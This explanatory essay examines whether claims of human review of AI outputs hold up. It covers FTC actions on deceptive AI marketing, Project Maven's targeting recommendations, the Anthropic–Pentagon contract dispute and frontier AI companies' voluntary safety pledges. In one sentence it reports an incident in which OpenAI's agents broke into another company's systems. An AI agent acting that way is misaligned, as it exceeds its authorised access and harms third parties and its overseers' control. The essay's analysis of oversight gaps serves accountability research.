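Under its settlement with Texas, described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), Pieces must define any accuracy figure it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, or have an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must tell customers about its products' known limitations and potentially harmful uses, and it may not misrepresent the products' accuracy or how it tests and monitors them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI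 Firm Over False Claims* (2024), but the settlement didn't include a penalty. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years and that Texas can end it sooner.

Pieces had advertised human supervision as one reason for its low error rate, but the company said the hallucination rate was the "sole focus" of the settlement. The ban on misrepresenting its monitoring would presumably still cover a false statement about who checks the summaries. The requirement to define advertised figures would also suit oversight claims, since a vendor that advertised "98% human-reviewed" would have to explain what it counted as a review.

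### What the FTC pursues now

In his July 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump told the FTC to reconsider past investigations and orders that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, defended the decision on the grounds that the original complaint hadn't claimed that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its customers would deceive anyone.

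By that reasoning, a vendor probably isn't liable just because an insurer could use its software to rubber-stamp denials. But if the vendor's own logs show doctors approving denials in two seconds, and the insurer tells patients that doctors study each case, the vendor would have a harder time claiming it didn't know.

The FTC has continued to act against false claims about what AI products do. Mufarrige cites Workado, which advertised that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. Its internal tests had allegedly shown 53.2% on non-academic text, barely better than chance. The FTC (2026) also finalised orders in August requiring Cox Media Group and two smaller firms to pay $930,000 in total. The three firms had sold small businesses an AI service that supposedly targeted advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices. According to the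 FTC, the service didn't listen to anyone and consisted of resold email lists.

Some penalties are smaller than they look. Air AI, which sold "conversational AI" with promises of business growth, agreed to an $18 million judgment but will pay only $50,000 because it can't afford more, the news site CFO Dive reports.

*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a proposed policy statement from July 2026. Under the proposal, a wrong output would not in itself be an offence, but a company could break the law by misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are. A disclosure in the fine print wouldn't be enough to correct a false expectation. The proposal is mainly about AI companies that secretly steer their systems' answers. If the same reasoning were applied to oversight, a vendor could be at legal risk if it promised human control on its home page but left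 all review to the customer in the fine print of its terms.

In *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases*, Atleson (2025) counted at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over allegedly deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools. Atleson, a former FTC lawyer, notes that the agency protects consumers and business customers, but tends to focus on small and medium-sized ones because large firms can presumably protect themselves. So a big hospital chain would do better to rely on its contract than to wait for the FTC.

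### When the human was real and the AI was not

In most of these cases, the company exaggerated what its software could do. Some companies have gone further and hidden the people who did the software's work.

Presto Automation sold software that took orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American companies tell investors, found that Presto had falsely claimed its product eliminated human order-taking. People had to step in for the vast majority of orders. Presto settled without paying a fine.

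In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors, from whom he had raised more than $40 million. They allege that he claimed AI completed customers' purchases when the automation rate was effectively zero and contractors, many in the Philippines, entered the orders manually.

These companies hid human workers, which is easier to prove than a false claim of human oversight. Hidden workers need wages, computers and instructions, and any of them can talk to a reporter. A review that never happened may leave only a gap in a log, or a log full of approvals that looks normal. The victims also differ. Investors who lose millions can hire lawyers and turn to the SEC, whereas someone who loses her housing benefit may never learn that software was involved.

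### Why false claims of review go unpunished

As of October 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a company specifically for falsely claiming that people reviewed an AI system's outputs. There may be undisclosed investigations, since the FTC's policy is to keep most inquiries into advertisers' evidence private until it finishes them.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled in a private lawsuit over Uber's dismissal of several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court found that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than symbolic, and applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The outcome depended on whether Uber, which held the evidence, could show that its staff had done a real review.

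American regulators have also acted against false claims about other kinds of checking. In September 2026 a Texas court partly ruled against a social media platform before trial, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (September 15, 2026)*. Texas had accused the platform of not consistently removing content that broke its rules, despite promising to. This suggests that a company can be liable when its description of a safeguard doesn't match what happens, but it is easier to observe whether content was removed than whether a reviewer paid attention.

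Vague wording is one obstacle to a similar case over AI oversight. If a promise is true when read narrowly, such as that staff "can" override the software, the seller will rely on that reading, and the regulator will have to show that reasonable customers understood the promise to mean more.

A customer may also have the evidence but not want to use it. An insurer that bought software to process claims faster may be happy with two-second reviews. It would have to expose its own conduct to prove the vendor's claim was false, and a confidentiality clause may give it another excuse to stay silent.

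Finally, the people whom a missing review harms usually have no contract with the vendor. Suppose officers use the accept-fifty button to send out 1,000 refusals without review. If 10% were wrong and officers would have corrected 80% of those, 80 people wrongly lost their benefit because the reviews were missing. They can't tell from their refusal letters that they are not among the other 920, whose result would have been the same anyway, and each would have to show that a careful officer would have decided differently. The city could help by including a right for claimants to enforce the review clause themselves in the contract, where national law allows this, and by stating in every letter who reviewed the case.

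### How the records come out

When a vendor and its customer both prefer silence, outsiders mostly depend on lawsuits, insiders and journalists.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Discovery can cover a company's design documents and financial forecasts, as in the UnitedHealth case, but it is slow. The judge's order in that case came 28 months after the suit began. The claims must first survive any attempt to dismiss them, so plaintiffs need some evidence before they can demand more. Courts often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and a settlement can end the case before the public sees much of the material.

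Journalists can supply that first evidence. ProPublica's report on review times at Cigna appeared before the patients' lawsuits. The news site The Information reported on the manual work at Nate in 2022, almost three years before prosecutors brought charges. But journalists need documents or people willing to talk, and they tend to pursue large companies and striking numbers, so they are unlikely to investigate a local benefits office whose officers spend ninety seconds on each file.

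The reviewers are often the best witnesses, and where public money is involved, they may also have a financial reason to come forward. The US False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent bills and keep a share of the money recovered. If a Medicare vendor knowingly billed for clinicians' reviews that never took place, an employee might be able to sue under the Act.

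A reviewer who reports rubber-stamping is usually admitting that she did it herself. Her name is on the approvals, and she may fear losing her job or even her professional licence. Ordinary protection against retaliation for reporting a colleague's misconduct won't reassure her much. A buyer can therefore insist on a contract that lets reviewers speak privately to the independent auditor and protects those who admit they approved cases without reading them because they had no time.

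## Military decision support: promises about uses outsiders cannot inspect

Armed forces and their suppliers make the same promise as hospitals and insurers, that a person always decides, but secrecy prevents most checks on it. Outsiders can't time the reviews or plant errors in the queue, and they rarely learn whether software had any part in a strike. Insiders also face greater risks than in insurance, where a reviewer who tells a journalist that she approved denials without reading them may lose her job. A military officer who describes how his unit approved a target may go to prison, because the details are usually classified.

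### What Maven does, and who decides

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, started Project Maven in 2017 to speed up targeting with AI. Google was an early partner but left in 2018, after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, describes two main parts of Maven. Computer-vision models, trained on drone footage and other images, pick out vehicles, people and other objects in new footage. Palantir's Maven Smart System then shows these detections on one screen with data from satellites, radar and written reports. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, calls the system "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Each dot on the map carries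 information such as what is at the location and whether it is friendly. The system also suggests which targets to hit, with which weapons and in what order, according to International Business Times Australia's *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War* (2026).

A military commander is supposed to weigh these suggestions and decide. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC in 2026 that it is "not our role to decide life or death", and that "responsibility always remains with the military organization". Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the US military also says humans make the final decisions.

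These statements establish who decides and who takes the blame, but not how long a commander has to decide, what he sees besides the recommendation, or how often he rejects one. Palantir doesn't employ the commanders, so it can't promise much about their work. But it could say what its software records about their decisions and whether an approval can go through before anyone has opened the evidence.

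### Ten minutes per target

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave the most specific public figures on staffing in an interview that Democracy Now! quotes. He said that in the second Gulf War, 50 to 100 people spent six months planning for about 1,000 targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

Over two weeks, a planner working 24 hours a day would have had about ten minutes for each of 2,000 targets, and one working 12 hours a day would have had about five. By the same account, each target in the earlier war took roughly 50 to 100 hours of work, assuming a 40-hour week.

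Sankar was promoting his company's product and may have been speaking loosely. He was also describing planning, so other officers and military lawyers may have examined each target afterwards. His figures show that whoever reviewed the plans could no longer rely on a large staff having studied each target for days, but they don't prove that commanders approved strikes without reading the plans.

The number of strikes doesn't settle the matter either. The Trump administration said that US forces had hit 11,000 targets by about the 32nd day of the war, or some 340 a day. If an officer spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take about 115 hours a day. Ten officers on 12-hour shifts could do that, and a large headquarters could certainly provide them. Officers may also have reviewed some of the targets before the war began. But the published totals are equally consistent with two officers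 on the same shifts approving every target, with about four minutes for each.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a critical article in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found the target, or only that an officer used its map. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a long-term status meant to secure its funding.

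Even less information is available about accuracy. International Business Times Australia reports that Maven classifies about 60% of targets correctly, compared with 84% for experienced analysts, but gives no source for either number. Without knowing which images and conditions the figures cover, a reader can't tell how many mistakes reach a commander.

### What an inspector would need to see

To confirm that commanders examine each recommendation, an inspector with a security clearance would need much the same evidence as an auditor at an insurer: the software's logs, the duty roster, any daily targets for the number of strikes, and private conversations with the officers. She would also need the rules on who may approve which strikes.

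Planting errors to test whether officers catch them would be far too dangerous in live operations, but it could be done in an exercise, for instance by labelling a clinic in recorded footage as a command post. Officers are under less pressure in an exercise than in a war, so experts outside the chain of command should also re-examine a random sample of real decisions.

Anyone checking a promise of human oversight would have to check the officers' information as well as their diligence. Early in the Iran war, a US strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 165 people, most of them children. At the end of March 2026 the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a part. If a database still listed such a building as a military site, a commander could compare the recommendation with the database, find that they agreed, and approve the strike in good faith. He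 would need a recent picture, or a colleague who knew the place, to find the error.

The Pentagon's inspector general or congressional staff with clearances could do this work. The public would still have to trust their summary, but it could include numbers. The military has good reasons to hide how it found a particular target. It has much weaker reasons to hide the median review time or the share of recommendations that officers rejected, especially if the Pentagon published these figures a year later. An enemy might learn something from them about how fast American commanders work, but Palantir's executives already advertise that speed on television.

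### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published an analysis of the results of strikes in Somalia after Maven was introduced there. The analysis doesn't measure human review, but outsiders can sometimes observe the results of strikes, unlike the review itself.

Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Manson reports that Maven arrived there in December 2017, and Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row is calculated from the first two.

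| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The higher rate is also uncertain, because the gap between one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) and one in five of 153 (about 31) could easily arise by chance.

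The comparison also does not separate Maven's effect from that of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the rules there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without AI. Which strikes used Maven remains classified, and The Intercept itself considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases.

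Still, one would expect a tool for finding more targets faster to increase strikes. Shabibi found no evidence that the technology reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as Bot Mutiny relays it, includes no figures. The article has no response from the Pentagon, the only party that could identify which strikes used Maven.

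A case from Syria shows that outsiders can learn little about human oversight from knowing that a person made the final decision. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected the survivor's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The commander made the final decision, but outsiders don't know what else he saw before making it or how long he looked.

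### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Palantir promises that the military makes the decisions. Anthropic, whose Claude models had become part of Maven, went further and tried to restrict what the military could do with them.

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would, among other aims, "enhance military decision making", according to documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

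In September 2025, according to Anthropic's later court petition, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). In such warfare, weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

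Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to recount what happened next. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave the company until the 27th to accept the language. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

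Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

Among the Pentagon's stated reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, but Michael wrote that it raised concern that the company might disable its software. If a vendor can lose a customer by asking how its product was used, other vendors will have a reason not to check how customers use theirs.

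### Two rulings under two laws

Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under Section 3252, a procurement law. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, denied it a hearing beforehand, and gone beyond what the law allows. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivering them, but dropped this claim when the evidence contradicted it. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Lin noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. She blocked Trump's government-wide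 ban and Hegseth's order against military contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that someone could "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that this requires no bad intent. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the court said the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The court accepted that the company's public advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

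Both rulings can stand. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which is narrower, but said her ruling doesn't control cases under the 2018 Act. The courts seem to disagree about why the government acted. Contractors still have to keep Claude out of the military work that the remaining order covers, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises, but Lin's ruling leaves them free to do other business with Anthropic.

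Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported as of 20 November.

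That day, Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Earlier in the year, US forces had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

The dispute is some evidence of Anthropic's integrity, since the company kept to a stated limit when that was expensive, but it doesn't show that the military respected the limit while using Claude. Lin found that Anthropic has no backdoor access to the models it delivers for national-security systems, so the company presumably can't see most of what happens there.

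### What the Pentagon's own rules require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is useful for comparing Anthropic's limit with OpenAI's. Its January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

The directive permits such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every attack. A commander might choose an area and a time, release a weapon there and let it pick its own targets, if the Pentagon considers that appropriate.

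Most of the directive covers what must happen before anyone uses the weapon. Developers have to test it rigorously under realistic conditions. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development begins, and again before troops receive them. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including certain human-supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

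Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon under this definition, because a person orders the attack. The laws of war still require that person to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. But neither those laws nor the directive sets a minimum time for reviewing a recommendation.

### Three clauses that sound alike

After its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's objections to directing autonomous weapons and to mass domestic surveillance. The part of the contract OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes, and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

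Anthropic's ban applied regardless of Pentagon policy, while OpenAI's clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The directive doesn't generally require a person to approve each attack. The table shows how the wording would apply in three invented cases.

| Case | Anthropic's bar | OpenAI's published clause | "All lawful uses" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends a target and an officer approves it after ten seconds | Doesn't apply | Probably doesn't apply | Allows it if the strike is lawful |
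| AI chooses and attacks targets, and no law or policy requires human control | Forbids it | Doesn't forbid it | Allows it |
| AI chooses and attacks targets although Pentagon policy requires human control | Forbids it | Forbids it | May allow it, if breaking the policy isn't unlawful |

OpenAI's clause makes a difference in the third case because it turns an internal Pentagon policy into a contractual duty. Otherwise, the Pentagon could waive the policy without breaching any promise to OpenAI.

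It is less clear what would happen if the Pentagon rewrote the directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't loosen the limits. The published text cites the directive by its 2023 date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. The two sides could therefore disagree about which version applies, and outsiders might never hear of a dispute over a classified operation.

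OpenAI revised the agreement within days to prohibit anyone from intentionally using its AI for domestic surveillance of Americans. The new wording is closer to a limit of its own, but the word "intentionally" still allows surveillance that picks up Americans by accident.

None of the three clauses would stop an officer from approving Maven's recommendations without reading them. The public argument was about weapons that attack without anyone's approval, but the more immediate problem with decision support is that people can approve recommendations with little review. According to International Business Times Australia, Maven was using language models such as Claude by 2025, and Anthropic's two limits allowed that use as long as a person made the decision.

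### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that a supplier shouldn't restrict lawful military choices. Unlike a software company, elected leaders and commanders answer to the public for how they fight. Commanders also can't plan around software that might not carry out an order. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects on behalf of the America First Policy Institute to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court took the same worry seriously and described AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

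This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, and Lin agreed that it may do so. The appeals court's majority thought it also justified a national-security label, partly because checking every contractor's every use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

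The two sides describe the restrictions differently. Michael said on television that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Anthropic says in its petition that it gave up everything except the two limits. Someone with the full contract and correspondence could settle this, but the more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained are heavily redacted.

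Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Tests could in principle confirm or refute the claim about reliability, and it could stop being true as the technology improves. Maven's history gives it a little support. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. But those were early vision models, so their accuracy is weak evidence about a language model in 2026.

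If AI is too unreliable to attack on its own, its recommendations also need careful checking when a person gives the order. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too readily, makes that check weaker than it looks. A vendor that opposes autonomous attacks because AI is unreliable should therefore want to know how much time officers have to check each recommendation, but it can't find out.

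OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards and limits on where its models run. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud and not install them on weapons, keep control of its safety filters, and keep staff with security clearances involved. These measures could be more dependable than a contract clause, because a drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a data centre. But a model in the cloud can still draw up a target list for a person to approve, and no filter can detect whether that person reads it. If OpenAI's filters ever blocked a lawful use that the Pentagon wanted, the appeals court's reasoning might also apply to OpenAI.

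Critics doubt that private contracts can replace public rules. The parties can change a contract in private, and it doesn't bind the next supplier. The public may not be able to read it, as The Intercept's lawsuit shows. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* says the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would apply whichever company's software the military used. Amodei himself has called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report incidents.

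A public rule can leave the same gap as a contract. In the week of 18 November 2026, governments at a United Nations conference were deciding whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to The Intercept, the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target. A country could comply fully with such a treaty and still let an officer approve one of Maven's recommendations every few seconds.

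## What competition does to an honest promise

Suppose two vendors review claims for insurers using reviewers they employ, and both brochures promise that "a qualified professional reviews every case". Reviewers spend five minutes on each case at the careful vendor and ten seconds at the hasty one. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the careful vendor pays $5 per case and the hasty one about $0.17. An insurer that compares the brochures sees the same promise at two prices, so the careful vendor looks more expensive but no better.

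### Lemons, and goods that are harder to judge than lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how this can ruin a market. The seller knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a car with hidden defects, but the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer what an average car is worth. That is too little for the owners of the best cars, so they stop selling. The average car on sale is now worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars are withdrawn. In the extreme case only lemons are left, even though plenty of buyers would pay a fair price for a sound car if they could recognise one.

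The same thing can happen to the careful vendor. Suppose an insurer would pay up to $8 per case for careful review, which costs the vendor $5, and $0.50 for a ten-second glance. If the insurer thinks half of all vendors are careful, it will pay at most the average, $4.25, which doesn't cover the careful vendor's cost. Careful vendors can survive only if the insurer believes that at least 60% of vendors are careful (0.6 × $8 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $5). Otherwise they have to leave or speed up, and the insurer gets glances even though it would have paid $3 more for careful review than it costs to provide.

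The quality of a car is easier to judge, because a lemon eventually breaks down. Human review is closer to what economists call a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A wrongly refused claim looks like a correctly refused one in the insurer's files, and in both cases the log shows that the reviewer approved the refusal. The insurer could therefore use the hasty vendor for ten years and be satisfied.

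Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose AI products when they can't see the quality. In each of ten rounds, participants could make a decision themselves, such as whether a hotel review was fake, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Without any information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and learned little from experience. Participants who could see each system's accuracy, but not its data quality, avoided lemons much more often. This gain was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, though it shrank when lemons dominated the market.

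One accurate number per product can therefore help buyers a lot. But the experiment simulated the sellers, so good vendors couldn't leave the market or bad ones manipulate their figures. Participants also learned how good a system was after using it, which buyers of human review often don't.

In theory, careful vendors should prove that they are careful, but Erlei and colleagues point out that this often doesn't happen, because sellers publish favourable figures and bury the others. The theory assumes that proof is free. The best vendor then publishes it, and the next best follows, because buyers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, until only the worst vendor has nothing to show. But proof costs money. The benefits office in the earlier example would need about 930 hours of staff time to show that its officers improve on the software.

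A careful vendor can also stand out by offering a guarantee. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) gives the example of car dealers, whose guarantees signal that their cars are good because guarantees are expensive for anyone who sells lemons. The careful vendor could offer the insurer $50 for every case in a random audit that nobody had properly reviewed. The hasty vendor can copy the sentence in the brochure for free, but if the auditor looks at 10% of cases, matching the guarantee would lose it about $5 per case, which is more than the $4.83 it saves. This works only if the auditor can tell a proper review from a glance and the insurer collects what it is owed.

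### How large a penalty would have to be

Over 100,000 cases a year, the hasty vendor saves about $483,000. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a regulator catches it. On average, cheating pays unless the penalty is larger than the saving divided by the chance of getting caught:

$483,333 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $9.7 million.

This assumes that the vendor keeps the whole saving, cares only about its average profit, and loses nothing but the penalty if the regulator catches it. It also assumes that the chance of getting caught is the same every year and doesn't depend on how badly the vendor cheats. Managers who fear disgrace or prison would need less deterrence. A vendor that uses its savings to undercut rivals may need more, because it also gains their customers.

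Real penalties are much smaller. New York City fines a single continuing violation of its hiring-tool law at most $547,500 a year, which would deter this vendor only if the chance of getting caught were above 88%. The $193,000 that DoNotPay paid the FTC is less than half of what this vendor saves in a year. A regulator also can't keep raising the amount, because a company that has only $2 million can't lose more than that.

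Raising the chance of catching the vendor is usually more practical. At a 50% chance, the penalty needs to be only about $970,000. This is partly why tamper-evident logs and unannounced audits are worth paying for.

### What AI companies did with their voluntary promises

Vendors of decision support rarely publish enough to track a promise over several years. There is better evidence about the companies that build the most capable AI models, because they publish more, but their promises concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, rather than the review of insurance claims.

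In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies, including Palantir, IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

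A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it also gets a zero. Some commitments also fit some signatories poorly, since not all of them mainly build models. The scores therefore can't show how many promises companies broke or whether rivalry contributed, but they show how little an outsider could confirm a year or more after most of the companies had signed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the commitments' design, because nobody set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them.

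Anthropic's pledge to pause is a clearer example of what rivalry can do. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development or deployment if its safeguards weren't adequate for a more capable model. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

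Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the stricter requirements might be impossible for any company to meet alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Otherwise, it does not promise to stop. It kept its existing safeguards and now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models.

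People disagree about whether this broke a promise. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that a footnote in earlier versions of the policy had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals didn't match them. An insider writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but concedes that readers could easily think it had bound itself. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a pledge the company wouldn't have kept, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

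They also describe a problem with the old policy that applies to any promise with a trigger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. The benefits office has to turn off much of the software if its officers miss their targets, so it would have a similar reason to make the tests easy if it ran them itself.

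OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes an exception that lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These are real restrictions, and customers at least know in advance what could change. But under the last condition, the weaker the other developer's safeguards are, the further OpenAI could lower its own, as long as the overall risk didn't meaningfully increase. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the exception may change.

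Competition doesn't always override safety commitments. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow its releases. This is OpenAI's own account, and it followed the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Still, competitors could exploit the delay.

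The newest voluntary promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did the president of OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Palantir's executives attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign, which may mean little because the accord is aimed at frontier models.

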